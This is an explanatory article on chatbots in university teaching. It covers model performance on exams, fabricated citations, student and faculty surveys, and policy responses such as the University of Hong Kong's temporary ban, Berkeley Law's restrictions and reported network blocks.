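# Chatbots in university teaching: educators' concerns, bans and supervised work, and whether these protect learning

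## How chatbots changed university coursework

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and instructions in fluent text. The best known is ChatGPT, released by OpenAI in November 2022. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude work similarly. A student can paste an essay question or a problem sheet into any of them and get back work fit to hand in. Universities have reacted by banning chatbots, moving graded work into supervised rooms, and in many cases buying access to the same products for all their students. Teachers worry partly about cheating. They also fear that the answers are unreliable, that students stop organising ideas for themselves, and that a finished assignment no longer shows that anyone did the thinking behind it.

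### What a chatbot does with an assignment

These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), statistical models that developers train on a vast body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train the models further to give answers that people rate as helpful. To answer a prompt, a chatbot repeatedly predicts the next piece and adds it to the text so far. It can produce an essay with a thesis, paragraphs and, on request, references, as well as worked solutions to a problem set or code for a programming task. Newer "reasoning" models generate long stretches of working before they give the answer to a problem.

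The basic procedure chatbots use to generate text doesn't include looking up facts, so they can produce false statements in the same confident prose as true ones, a problem usually called hallucination. Many current chatbots can search the web, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

In early 2023, chatbots' errors were obvious. In *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT four real exams from the University of Minnesota, with a total of 95 multiple-choice and 12 essay questions, and graded the answers blind as part of their normal marking. ChatGPT averaged a C+, a low pass. Chatbots did worse with references. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and then searched for the 636 works cited. They found that 55% of the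 references from GPT-3.5, the older model, did not exist, compared with 18% of those from GPT-4.

In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 5,579 questions from the exams, assignments and exercises of 50 courses at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. They put each question to the models in eight ways and took the most common answer, as a student who knew nothing of the subject might do. GPT-3.5 got 52% right and GPT-4 got 66%. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 would have passed 89% of the courses on their multiple-choice questions and 77% on their open questions, excluding projects. It did worse on mathematical derivations and on questions that instructors rated as harder.

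Those scores are now out of date. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues at University College London (2026) tested successive models on undergraduate physics questions. Human markers gave no credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. In late 2024, GPT-4o scored 85% in classical mechanics and in quantum mechanics but only 56% in electromagnetism. A year later, the three newest models scored between 97% and 100% in all three subjects. Part of the rise in electromagnetism may be due to the later round's shorter question set, which left out a circuit problem that nearly all the early models had failed. However, Gemini 3.0 Pro got full marks on a version of that problem in a separate test of diagram questions.

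Diagrams had been a physics teacher's main way to write questions that chatbots couldn't answer. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) tested o4-mini, an older, inexpensive OpenAI model, on 1,203 problems from a standard first-year textbook. It solved 96% of the text-only problems and 79% of those with an image. That gap has since narrowed a great deal, as the best late-2025 model in the London tests scored 100% on diagram questions in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96% in quantum mechanics.

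Chatbots have improved similarly in other subjects. Law professors at the University of Maryland have graded OpenAI's models on the same curve as their own students. GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned grades from D to B+, while its successor o3 earned three A+s in spring 2025, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 earned between B+ and A+, no clear gain on the year before, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors warn that this may be noise in a small sample, and a model that already gets A+s has little room to improve on a student scale. In computing, Pisan's *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) starts from the premise that LLMs can complete most assignments in an introductory AI course.

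Chatbots still make mistakes with references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test on topics in orthopaedic surgery, found that about 7% of references (195 of 2,736) were invented. Fewer than half were correct in every detail, though one wrong page number was enough to fail. Unreliable answers are therefore a greater concern for a literature review than for a physics problem sheet. Greater accuracy does not address the other concerns and may make them worse, because a student who rarely finds mistakes in the chatbot's answers has less reason to work through them.

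### How many students use chatbots

Nearly all undergraduates use AI for their coursework, at least in Britain. In December 2025 the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for its *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), with sponsorship from Kortext, a maker of digital study tools. 95% of students said they used AI in some way, and 94% said they had used it to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half in 2024.

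The 94% includes very different uses. Sixty-one per cent had asked a chatbot to explain a concept and 49% to summarise an article. A quarter had edited generated text before putting it into their work, and 12% had pasted it in directly, up from 3% two years earlier.

American figures are lower, mainly because the question is narrower. In October 2025, 57% of US college students said they used AI in their coursework at least weekly, according to Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*, which draws on 3,801 students from an opt-in online panel. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), a newer survey, asked students about their classmates as well as themselves. In the national sample of 1,003 students, whose answers Dartmouth (2026) published in October, 8% said they copied and pasted AI text with little editing, while 50% thought their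 peers did. Students have reason to understate their own misuse and can only guess at other people's, so neither figure reliably measures how common the practice is. The suspicion still affects how students see their coursework, with 70% saying that AI had made take-home work unfair.

### Take-home work and supervised assessment

Take-home work is graded work that students do out of the teacher's sight: homework, essays, projects and take-home exams. In supervised assessment, someone watches the student work on paper, on a locked-down computer or aloud. British universities call this invigilation, and American universities call it proctoring.

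Teachers had good reasons to rely on take-home work long before the pandemic. A research essay needs weeks of reading, drafting and revision, which don't fit into a three-hour exam. Weekly problem sets keep students practising through the term instead of cramming at the end. Take-home work also needs no exam hall or supervising staff, which matters in a course with several hundred students.

When the pandemic closed exam halls, many British universities replaced their traditional exams with papers that students had 24 hours to complete at home, often with open books, as Stephenson and Armstrong recount. Some universities returned to the old format when the restrictions ended, and others kept the new one. The home exams already raised doubts about cheating, but a student who wanted someone else to write the answers had to find that person and usually pay them. A chatbot can write the answers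 in a minute or so for little or no money.

The courses most exposed to chatbots are often the least able to change. At EPFL, GPT-4 averaged 70% on questions from the largest courses, those with more than 300 students, and about 60% on questions from other courses. Borges and colleagues note that large courses have fewer ways to monitor students and that many are compulsory.

### Performance and learning

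A problem set gives the teacher something to grade and makes the student practise. As long as students had to do the work to have anything to hand in, few teachers needed to separate these two purposes.

Psychologists distinguish performance from learning. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, use "performance" for what a teacher can observe during instruction or practice, and "learning" for the lasting change that shows up later, when the student must remember the material or apply it to something new. In university coursework, performance is the quality of what the student hands in, while learning is what the student can later do unaided.

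Suppose two students submit the same correct solution to a circuit problem. One spent an hour on it and made two false starts, the other copied it from a chatbot, and both get the same grade. In an exam six weeks later, with a new circuit and no chatbot, the first student solves the problem and the second does not know where to begin.

The example assumes its outcome. A third student, who got stuck and had the chatbot explain the one unclear step, might do better than either of the other two. But the example does show that the teacher could not have told from the grade on the submitted work which student was which. *Learning versus performance* starts from early research on animals and motor skills, which showed that learning can also take place without any visible change in performance. To find out what students have learned, a researcher needs an unaided test, meaning one taken without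 a chatbot.

### How universities have responded

Universities and individual teachers have tried eight main measures, often several at once:

- A use ban forbids students to use chatbots for some or all coursework, whether or not anyone can enforce the rule. The University of Hong Kong issued one of the first, in February 2023.
- An access block makes a chatbot, or one of its functions, unavailable by technical means, either on a network or at the provider.
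- A device ban keeps laptops, tablets and phones out of the classroom.
- Detection software estimates from the wording of an assignment whether a chatbot wrote it.
- Supervised assessment puts the graded work in front of an invigilator, which in some courses has meant a return to handwriting.
- An oral exam requires the student to answer aloud, and the examiner can follow up on a weak answer.
- Guided use gives students a chatbot that the teacher has designed or limited, for example a course tutor that withholds full solutions.
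- A campus-wide licence gives every student an account with a commercial chatbot at the university's expense.

In the British survey, 38% of students said that their institution provided AI tools, up from 23% in 2025 and 9% in 2024. Advance HE's summary of the results lists ChatGPT as by far the most common of these tools, followed by Microsoft Copilot. Of the same students, 65% agreed that the way their institution assessed them had changed a lot in response to AI. A student can have a university licence for a tool that their lecturer bans. Policies can also change quickly within a single course. Pisan's course at the University of Washington Bothell had no rule on AI in 2023 and required students to use it in 2026.

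These measures affect different parts of a course. An invigilated exam stops students from using a chatbot to earn the grade, but they can still use one for every exercise meant to prepare them. A device ban may protect attention in lectures, but it doesn't stop students from using a chatbot to write their essays.

### How researchers measure an effect

Simple comparisons are a poor way to find out whether any of this helps students learn, because they don't establish cause. If students who use chatbots heavily get lower exam marks, the chatbots may have held them back, or students who were already struggling may have turned to chatbots for help.

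In a randomised trial, the researcher assigns students by lottery, say half to study with a chatbot and half without, and later gives everyone the same test. Because only the lottery decides who uses the chatbot, the two groups should be alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, provided they are large enough. If their scores differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause. The result applies to the students, chatbot and weeks studied, and the test measures learning only if students take it unaided.

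Trials use different tests and marking scales, so researchers convert the results to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the scores are. The effect is the chatbot group's average score minus the other group's average, divided by the SD. On an exam with an average of 70 and an SD of 10, about two-thirds of students score between 60 and 80 if the marks follow a bell curve. An effect of 0.2 SD on that exam is two marks, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to above about 58% of it, or to above only about 42% if the effect is negative. Most people would not notice a change of that size in one student. In a course of 500 students with a pass mark of 60, a fall of 0.2 SD would mean roughly 25 more failures.

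## What teachers say worries them: surveys and interviews

Most American university teachers who answer surveys expect chatbots to harm their students. In an autumn 2025 survey of 1,057 of them by the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) and Elon University, 95% predicted that students would rely on chatbots too much, 90% that critical thinking would weaken and 83% that attention spans would shrink. Seventy-eight percent said that cheating on their campus had increased since the tools became widely available. *The AI Challenge* (Watson and Rainie, 2026) gives the full results.

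The first three figures are forecasts, because the question was about future impact. The fourth is about the past, but few teachers can see cheating across a whole campus, and 18% said they didn't know. Teachers' reports from their own courses are firmer evidence. In those, 73% said they had dealt with misconduct cases involving chatbots, and 33% with a lot of them.

The respondents came from a list of teachers known to AAC&U, and Watson and Rainie warn that the survey is non-scientific and its results do not generalise to all college teachers. But a larger survey found much the same. *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Angehr, Bloem and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that the College Board, which runs the SAT, collected from 3,482 American college teachers in summer 2025. Of the roughly 3,000 who responded to a set of statements about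 the present, 89% agreed that AI tools make students overly dependent on technology for basic tasks, 85% that the tools make students less likely to develop critical thinking, and 84% that they make students less likely to engage deeply with the material. People tend to agree with survey statements, which may have pushed these figures up. But only 33% agreed that AI helps students develop better research skills, so the teachers were not simply agreeing with everything.

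A bigger problem is that teachers who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't. *Ahead of Midterms, Faculty Report Self-Censoring on DEI, Politics* (Whitford, 2026) covers a survey that the news site Inside Higher Ed and Hanover Research emailed to 100,296 faculty members. They received 1,665 full or partial responses, a response rate of less than 2%. The stated margin of error of 2.4 percentage points accounts only for random sampling error, not for the bias that would result if teachers who had spent the term on cheating cases were more likely to reply.

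Repeated surveys of the same university are better at showing change. *2 in 3 Harvard Professors Say AI Has Negative Impact* (Whitford, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of more than 460 professors in Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences said in 2026 that AI had had a negative effect on their courses, up from 42% a year earlier. Different people may have replied each year, but that alone is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 20 points.

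### Reliability: from wrong answers to answers the student can't explain

In spring 2023 David Bell, who teaches at Harvard's engineering school, saw no reason to change his coursework because AI had "failed miserably" on his own questions, he told The Harvard Crimson for *Nearly Half of Surveyed Faculty Pessimistic on AI Impact in Higher Ed*. Teachers of writing had reason to worry sooner. David Miller, who teaches English and philosophy at Mississippi College, recalls in College Board's *College Faculty Weigh in on the Role of AI in Higher Education* that he gave an early chatbot a prompt he had used for years in his introductory course and judged the result a solid B or B+.

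Many teachers still complain about errors. In the AAC&U survey, 88% named poor-quality output, including false or biased information, as an obstacle to using chatbots in their department's courses, and 79% thought it very necessary to teach students about hallucinations. The University of British Columbia (UBC) in Canada surveyed its teachers in February and March 2026 and received 491 complete responses. Some of those who avoided chatbots in their teaching said that checking and correcting the output took longer than writing the material themselves. A history professor in the College Board survey also had yet to find a use that didn't end in "fact-checking middling summaries".

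These complaints are mostly about the teacher's own work, where an expert reads the output, but a student who doesn't know the field can't easily recognise an invented reference or a misapplied theorem. In the Digital Education Council's *What Faculty Want* (January 2025), a survey of 1,681 teachers in 28 countries, 83% were concerned about students' ability to evaluate what a chatbot gives them.

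Better chatbots make fewer errors, but they don't make students any better at judging the output. The newest models in the London physics tests got nearly everything right, so teachers can no longer count on mistakes to reveal copied work. Every Learner Everywhere's *Time for Class 2026 Highlights the Intersection of AI-Integrated Assessment* describes how students can now produce work that may hide how much they understood or where they struggled. Suppose a student submits a chatbot's derivation and can't follow its third line. In 2023 that line might well have been wrong, and the teacher would have found the gap in the student's understanding while marking. If the line is correct, the student gets full marks without understanding it.

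In a small survey for *Integrating Generative AI-enhanced Cognitive Systems in Higher Education* (2026), students were more often concerned about the quality of chatbots' answers than about their own critical thinking and communication skills. Of about 60 students, 37 (62%) were very concerned about answer quality, while 32% expressed concern about their skills.

### Organising an argument

Teachers of writing-based subjects worry most that students skip the work between reading the question and handing in the essay. In the College Board survey, 74% of teachers believed that their students used AI to write essays or papers, and 84% agreed that it reduces students' ability to express original ideas. A writing professor was less concerned about the finished text than about losing "the inherent value in the [writing] process itself." A biology professor concluded, "I do not think I can assign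 research papers anymore." Those papers had been the main way students in that course brought together what they had learned.

Teachers disagree, however, about how much of the organising a student must do alone. Watson and Rainie's respondents judged five ways of using a chatbot for coursework:

| What the student does | Legitimate | Cheating | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorms and refines project ideas with a chatbot | 64% | 22% | 14% |
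| Has it check facts, fix citations and adjust the structure of a paper | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Writes a draft, asks what would earn an A under the marking criteria and makes the recommended edits | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Writes the paper from a detailed outline by the chatbot | 29% | 52% | 18% |
| Edits a first draft by the chatbot and hands it in | 11% | 76% | 13% |

Most of the teachers object to students using a chatbot's first draft and accept using one to brainstorm, but they disagree about outlines. A student who follows a chatbot's outline writes every sentence but does not decide what to argue, which points support the argument or what order they come in. The outline therefore removes most of the exercise if the teacher set the essay so that students would practise those decisions. A teacher who mainly wants to see whether students know the material may mind much less.

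Chatbots also let students study a course's topics out of order. A lecturer may put a topic in week eight because it depends on weeks five to seven, but a chatbot will explain it to a student who skipped all three. Teachers can see this as an advantage, and 47% of those in the College Board survey agreed that AI helps students learn at their own pace. Whether skipping ahead does harm depends on how much the later topic builds on the earlier ones, which varies between a mathematics course and an overview of modern poetry.

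### Policing, redesigning and differing rules

Chatbots have also disrupted the organisation of teaching. In the College Board survey, 72% of teachers reported at least minor challenges in managing students' use. Teachers of English, humanities, history and social science were the most likely to report them, and teachers of mathematics, engineering and health sciences were the least likely, although chatbots can do their problem sets too. Angehr and colleagues suggest that the effect on writing is easier to cope with in courses that use other forms of assessment or can return to them. A mathematics professor wrote that this was "not a problem for math" but a "big problem for the humanities."

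Redesigning assignments takes time that teachers of large courses don't have. One common suggestion is to split an essay into stages and follow each student's progress. A psychology lecturer objected that this is impossible "in classes with hundreds of students", and added that giving feedback on writing had come to feel like a waste of time. The lecturer had resorted to traditional exams, despite thinking they were a poor fit for many students.

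Interviews give more detail on how teachers divide their efforts. In *Faculty Experience with Generative AI Integration into the Teaching and Learning Process* (2026), two instructors had used Turnitin's AI detector, questioned students about the results and in several cases penalised them for misconduct. Others had turned to project work and some in-class writing. Accounts like these come from a few people, so they can't show how common each response is. They are good evidence of the work involved, because teachers know first-hand whether they questioned students or rewrote an assignment.

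Teachers also write most of the rules. In the AAC&U survey, 87% of teachers had set a chatbot policy for their own students, while only 35% said their department had one and 48% said their institution did. At Harvard, about a quarter of professors prohibit all AI use in class and 4% permit it entirely. The share that allows at least some use ranges from 63% in the arts and humanities to 84% in the social sciences. A student taking four courses may therefore have to learn four sets of rules, and an outline that is acceptable in one course may count as misconduct in another.

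Science and engineering teachers in focus groups for *STEM Faculty Perspectives on Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026) thought that university-wide rules would reduce confusion, but also that departments need room to use AI in ways that suit their subject. UBC's experience suggests that rules can differ and still be clear. In its 2024–25 student survey, 61% of students were unsure whether they could use chatbots in most of their courses. A year later, 89% said that instructors had communicated their expectations clearly in most or all courses. The two questions were not quite the same, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

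Some teachers respond to the extra work by using AI themselves. Whitford (2026), in *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use, Report Finds*, describes a report by the American Association of University Professors in which many users had reluctantly taken up the tools to cope with shrinking institutional support.

### Overreliance, critical thinking and attention

Overreliance was the one constant concern in the same focus groups. The teachers feared that students would become overreliant without intending to, and that their critical thinking and problem-solving would stall or get worse. *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025) reports that lecturers in vocational education also described copy-and-paste habits as a real risk.

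Teachers outside the United States share this worry. Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) covered 18,114 teachers and 27,284 students in 35 countries. Of the teachers, 73% agreed that students use AI at the expense of developing their own skills. In the United States and Canada, 80% agreed. The council's members include universities, so the respondents may work at institutions with a particular interest in AI.

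Some UBC teachers who avoid chatbots explained their fear by saying that learning happens in the "friction" of reading, writing and analysis, and that a student who bypasses it loses the skill. Psychologists have studied at length when difficulty helps learning and when it only slows students down, but these survey answers are teachers' theories of what is going wrong.

There is less evidence for the fear about attention spans. In written answers to the AAC&U survey, many teachers worried that AI was undermining deep reading and sustained attention. But the 83% figure is a prediction, and teachers comparing their 2025 students with those they remember from 2019 would find it hard to separate the effect of chatbots on concentration from that of phones, social media or schooling during the pandemic.

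Students share many of these concerns, so teachers are not just defending their own profession or the way they were taught. In the American survey by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 92% agreed that using AI harms writing. Two-thirds of the students in the global survey worried that AI could make learning too shallow. Among those who used it in their studies, 21% found problems harder to work through without it and 19% noticed that they retained less. In the smaller survey, where staff and students answered the same questions, students were more worried than staff about losing creativity and becoming too dependent.

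However, agreement between teachers and students does not measure learning, because students who report remembering less cannot know how much they would have remembered without a chatbot. In the global survey, 61% of student users also said that they now spent less time on repetitive tasks and more on thinking through ideas. Both reports could be true, even of the same student, and only a test taken without a chatbot would show the net effect on learning.

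Teachers also know only indirectly what students do at home. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*, a 2026 paper on AI-related courses, cites research by Saeli and colleagues showing that instructors may misjudge how much students use and trust chatbots and what help they want. A biology professor's report of having dropped the research paper is direct evidence that students in the course no longer write one, but the same professor's report that students think less critically is an impression, which may come largely from the students whose work looked suspicious.

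### Trust and office hours

Nearly nine in ten of the Harvard professors had received work that they knew or believed came from AI, and 64% felt at least somewhat confident that they could tell such work from a student's own. Only 12% had referred a case of unauthorised use to the honor council, which hears cheating cases, in the past year. Some of the others may have dealt with cases privately or decided that they couldn't prove them. Either way, the student may never learn that the teacher had doubts.

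The Inside Higher Ed survey found that AI had eroded professors' confidence in the authenticity of students' work and damaged trust. According to Government Technology, the expert panel behind the 2026 Horizon Report of EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, reached a similar view. In *Moral Lessons From the Demoralized*, Collins (2026) discusses the complaint that professors have become judge, jury and executioner in AI cases, and asks how good their evidence is. False accusations can seriously harm honest students.

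Söken (2026) argues in *What Your Students Aren't Telling You About AI* that students avoid discussing chatbots with instructors because asking what is allowed can sound like a confession. One student explained that nobody wanted to ask in case the teacher said it was cheating, so people used the tools secretly. This silence makes teachers' impressions less reliable and leaves students to work out the limits of acceptable use among themselves.

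Some teachers also fear that chatbots are drawing students away from office hours, the weekly times when they can come with questions. This is plausible, because students in the survey by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon valued AI for answering conceptual questions in real time, which is much of what office hours are for, and a chatbot is available at midnight before a deadline. But the surveys record opinions, and testing this claim would require counts of visits from before and after 2022. Even if visits had fallen, students might be getting good explanations sooner, or they might be missing the chance for a lecturer to notice that they had misunderstood something more basic than what they asked about. They would also lose contact with someone who might later advise them or write a reference.

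### Teachers who favour chatbots

A sizeable minority of American teachers, 34% in the College Board survey, had a positive view of AI in higher education, while 45% had a negative one. In the same survey, 55% agreed that AI helps students understand complex concepts through explanations suited to them, the most popular reason for liking it, and 44% thought it made students better writers through feedback and suggested revisions. The AAC&U survey found many fears but one clear hope, with 61% expecting AI to enhance and customise learning.

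The same teachers often have both hopes and fears. If 85% of a group agree that AI makes students less likely to develop critical thinking and 55% agree that it helps them grasp complex concepts, at least 40% must agree with both. These views are compatible. Researchers call it substitution when the chatbot does the task for the student, and augmentation when it explains or gives feedback and the student still does the task. A teacher can want augmentation and fear substitution, and may doubt that students will keep to augmentation when a deadline is close.

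Other supporters have rethought the assignments themselves. A business professor in the College Board survey had replaced research papers with applied projects and strongly encouraged students to use AI for them: "What I once called cheating I now call intelligent learning." The reasoning is that graduates will work with these tools, so courses should teach students to use them well. Only 25% of business and communications teachers had a negative view of AI in higher education, compared with 66% of English teachers. An English professor assigns an essay on a novel so that students practise reading and arguing, and the finished essay has little other value. For the business professor, producing a good project with AI may be the skill the course is meant to teach.

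Many teachers also value the time AI saves them. Users at UBC mentioned faster preparation, new ideas for exam questions and help with proofreading. One said the tools let them pursue ideas that would once not have been feasible. Only 7% of users graded students' work with AI. A computer science professor in the College Board survey was more willing to hand over grading and quiz-writing, to free up time for one-to-one mentoring and research.

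Teachers who have used AI in their work tend to view it more favourably than those who have not. They may have come to like it through using it, or they may have tried it because they already liked the idea. The same uncertainty applies to one of the most favourable figures in the global survey, the 63% of teachers who agreed that AI helps them teach better. The Digital Education Council put that statement only to teachers who used AI in their teaching, and 3,174 of them answered, far fewer than the survey's headline figure of 18,114.

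Teachers' opinions also differ widely by region. Asked to choose the statement that best described their feelings, 57% of teachers in Asia-Pacific said they were excited about AI and believed it could make learning more effective and accessible, while 29% saw it as a serious risk to human intellectual development. In the United States and Canada, 26% were excited and 55% saw a serious risk. In Latin America, 72% of 7,319 teachers had a positive view of AI in education, according to the Digital Education Council's *High Adoption, Conservative Usage*.

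The University of Kansas' *Worldwide, faculty express optimism about AI; in the U.S., not so much* suggests several reasons for North American teachers' pessimism, including low public trust in institutions and technology companies, college closures and job cuts, and a lack of direction from university leaders. The last reason has some support in the global survey, where 24% of teachers in the United States and Canada said their institution had no direction on AI, compared with 11% worldwide. The other reasons are reasonable guesses. If job insecurity or distrust of technology companies explains part of the gap, some of the pessimism in American surveys does not come from what teachers have seen in their students' work.

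## Bans, access blocks and device-free classrooms: what the policies say

Few universities forbid chatbots outright, although many teachers expect them to do harm. In *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 55 policy and guidance documents and found four that prohibit AI by default. Twenty-four permit it within limits, 14 leave the decision to individual teachers or programmes, four expect students to use it, three rely on students declaring their use, and six take no clear position.

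The four prohibitions come from Oxford, Stanford, the University of Toronto Mississauga and one faculty of Imperial College London. Ansari chose the documents for variety, and nearly half are British, so four in 55 is not an estimate for universities in general. About ten are publishers' rules for authors, which don't apply to coursework. Without those, roughly one in eleven documents is a prohibition.

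The count also depends on what qualifies as a ban. In *Silent on Code?*, Ho, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the public guidance of 27 Canadian institutions as of October 2026. Twelve forbid students to use AI unless their instructor permits it: eight of the 13 polytechnics, which teach mainly applied subjects, and four of the 14 research universities. Nine other research universities let the instructor decide and set no default. The difference matters only when an instructor hasn't announced a policy. Students at McMaster University must then assume that chatbots are forbidden, while McGill University advises students not to assume either way.

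American universities also tell students to check with their instructor before using AI. In *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 694 documents from 101 highly ranked US universities, identified nine recurring rules, and found this one at all 101. They found text telling students not to generate any content with AI at 91 universities, and text allowing AI for specified purposes also at 91, so at least 81 had both. One reason is that some of the text appears to be sample wording for teachers to put in a syllabus, such as a requirement to get "permission from me". A ban in a university's documents may therefore be something teachers can choose to adopt rather than a rule for students.

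The median university in that sample had six documents from four different offices. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian universities, argues that such policies don't fit on a scale from permission to prohibition, because a university can promote AI skills in general while forbidding AI in a particular assessment. An audit covered in Times Higher Education's *University AI policies ‘promise support but deliver surveillance’* (2026) found that two-fifths of UK universities have no publicly accessible AI policy.

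All these reviews describe stated rules, which students may not follow. The rules also change quickly. Ansari found that 32 of the 55 documents were marked as interim, under review or otherwise likely to change.

### The University of Hong Kong's temporary ban

In February 2023 the University of Hong Kong (HKU) banned ChatGPT and "any other AI-based tool" from its classes, coursework and assessments. Students could use these tools only with written permission from the course instructor, and the university would treat suspected violations as plagiarism, Yau and Chan reported in *University of Hong Kong temporarily bans students from using ChatGPT*. Read literally, the ban would have covered translation software and many grammar checkers. Ian Holliday, the vice-president for teaching and learning, described it as a short-term policy while the university worked out a permanent one.

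Holliday later gave two reasons, according to The Standard's *HKU makes U turn to allow ChatGPT use*. The university could not guarantee all students equal access to the tools, and it didn't know how to keep exams secure and fair. Neither reason is about whether students learn less with a chatbot. A university can solve unequal access by giving everyone an account, and HKU did so within months.

The university's Senate approved a new policy in June 2023, and HKU (2023) announced it in August. From September, students could use ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E in assignments unless a teacher specifically banned them, as Chen reported in *University of Hong Kong allows artificial intelligence program ChatGPT for students*. The interim rule had required students to get permission to use a chatbot, so the default reversed in about seven months.

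Access was less equal than the announcement implied, because each student got only 20 free prompts a month and those who could pay had more. One student told The Standard that 20 was far too few for someone with four or five assignments due. Another had already bought an unlimited subscription and saw no use for the free prompts. A year later, according to a message to staff by Holliday (2024) in *GenAI*, teachers had unlimited access to GPT-4o while students had an allowance worth one US dollar a month.

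HKU remained concerned about assessment and encouraged teachers to consider device-free exams, oral exams and live demonstrations, so restrictions on AI moved from all coursework to particular tasks. According to Universitas 21 (2025), a network of research universities, the 2023 framework was still in force in 2025, and the university was about to make six credits of AI and digital literacy compulsory for all undergraduates.

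### Berkeley Law's ban on outlining, drafting and editing

In May 2026, the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, replaced its AI rules with a ban on using AI for nearly every step of writing a paper. The ban took effect that summer and applies to all 1,120 students, according to California Courts Newsroom's *UC Berkeley Law School bans most AI use following plagiarism issues* (2026). The earlier rules dealt mainly with plagiarism and allowed students to use AI to correct grammar and get some research help, according to Daily Journal's *Berkeley law school adopts sweeping restrictions on student AI use* (2026).

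According to LawSites' *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026), Berkeley Law students may not use AI to conceptualise, outline, draft, revise, translate or edit any work they submit for credit, and they may not use it in any exam. The policy gives examples of each prohibited activity, including asking a chatbot to brainstorm a thesis (conceptualising), summarise a legal rule for a paper (drafting), point out repetitive passages (revising) or correct grammar (editing).

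These rules are much stricter than most teachers' views, at least in Watson and Rainie's survey, where most accepted brainstorming with a chatbot. Stanford Law School's *Use of Generative AI Technology* is also less strict. It lets students use AI to develop or refine their own ideas unless an instructor decides otherwise, provided they don't present generated content as their own work.

Students at Berkeley may use AI to find sources, such as cases and statutes, but must verify them. If a paper cites a nonexistent case, the school presumes that the student used AI in a prohibited way. Instructors may depart from the ban if they do so in writing, give notice and require students to disclose their AI use. Students who are unsure must first get a written answer from the instructor. This may deter some from asking, since Söken found that a question about what is allowed can sound like a confession.

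Interviews by Mehreen and colleagues with 20 students and 20 teachers suggest that a rule's wording also matters. Wording that equated passing off AI text with dishonesty could lead students to hide their AI use for fear of scrutiny, while wording that held them accountable for errors in AI output encouraged openness. The sample is small, and the interviews recorded what people thought they would do.

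Berkeley gives learning as the reason for its rule. The policy describes thinking as essential to good lawyering and is meant to make courses focus by default on the cognitive skills it requires. Chris Hoofnagle, a principal author of the rule, said the school had found its 2023 policy too liberal because a model could now write a research paper from start to finish. Hoofnagle wants students to write "the best possible paper that the student is capable of", even if a chatbot could improve it.

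This reason supports the ban on outlining better than the ban on correcting grammar. A student who has worked out the argument and then asks for help with articles and prepositions has done most of the thinking. Daniel Linna, who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern's law school, told the Daily Journal that the ban on translation and grammar correction could be hardest on international students, first-generation students and non-native speakers of English. Berkeley may have chosen a simple rule because a chatbot that corrects grammar can easily rewrite the sentence too, but the published reasons don't include that argument.

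Students may still use AI to prepare for class and tutor themselves, according to Hoofnagle. However, they may not upload readings, slides, assignments or class recordings. This restriction rules out some uses that augment students' own work as well as uses that substitute for it. For example, a first-year student can ask a chatbot to explain a doctrine of contract law but cannot give it the assigned reading and ask about a confusing paragraph.

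Bob Ambrogi, the lawyer and journalist who wrote the LawSites article, accepts that beginners must learn to read a case unaided but objects to extending the ban to all three years of the degree. Lawyers need to catch a chatbot's mistakes, and a classroom is a safer place to practise this than a client's case. Ambrogi suggests having students correct a deliberately flawed AI-written brief. Berkeley's instructors can still set that exercise, because they may give written permission to use AI, and the school also runs courses on AI skills. But students whose teachers never make an exception to the ban will get no such practice in their ordinary courses.

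Hoofnagle concedes that the rule has loopholes. General search engines and the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw now put AI-written summaries in ordinary search results, and the school "obviously can't ban search". Students who do only permitted research will therefore still read some AI-written accounts of the law.

### Blocking access on a network or at the provider

There is little evidence that any university has blocked chatbots on its own network to protect coursework. Students at Tulane University in New Orleans suspected a block when ChatGPT stopped working on the campus Wi-Fi shortly before final exams. The university denied it. Its head of information technology said ChatGPT itself was slowing traffic from the network because so many students were using it, as Moran reported in *Final exam crunch crashes ChatGPT*. At Fanshawe College in Ontario, where students had trouble reaching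 chatbots from their residences, a spokesperson told CFRL Radio that the college does not proactively block any LLM. An outside analyst said security systems on large networks can mistake unusual traffic for a threat.

RV University in Bengaluru, India, is the closest to a confirmed case of a technical block. TechStory's *Bengaluru colleges bans ChatGPT students used AI tools to pass exams* reported that the university had "blocked" ChatGPT for tutorials and lab sessions. But the article also described a written warning from the dean and random checks on whether students could reproduce their results, which would be less necessary if students couldn't reach the chatbot. The Hans India's *Use of ChatGPT banned in RV college* described a bar on using ChatGPT for academic work on campus, which sounds more like a ban on use than a technical block.

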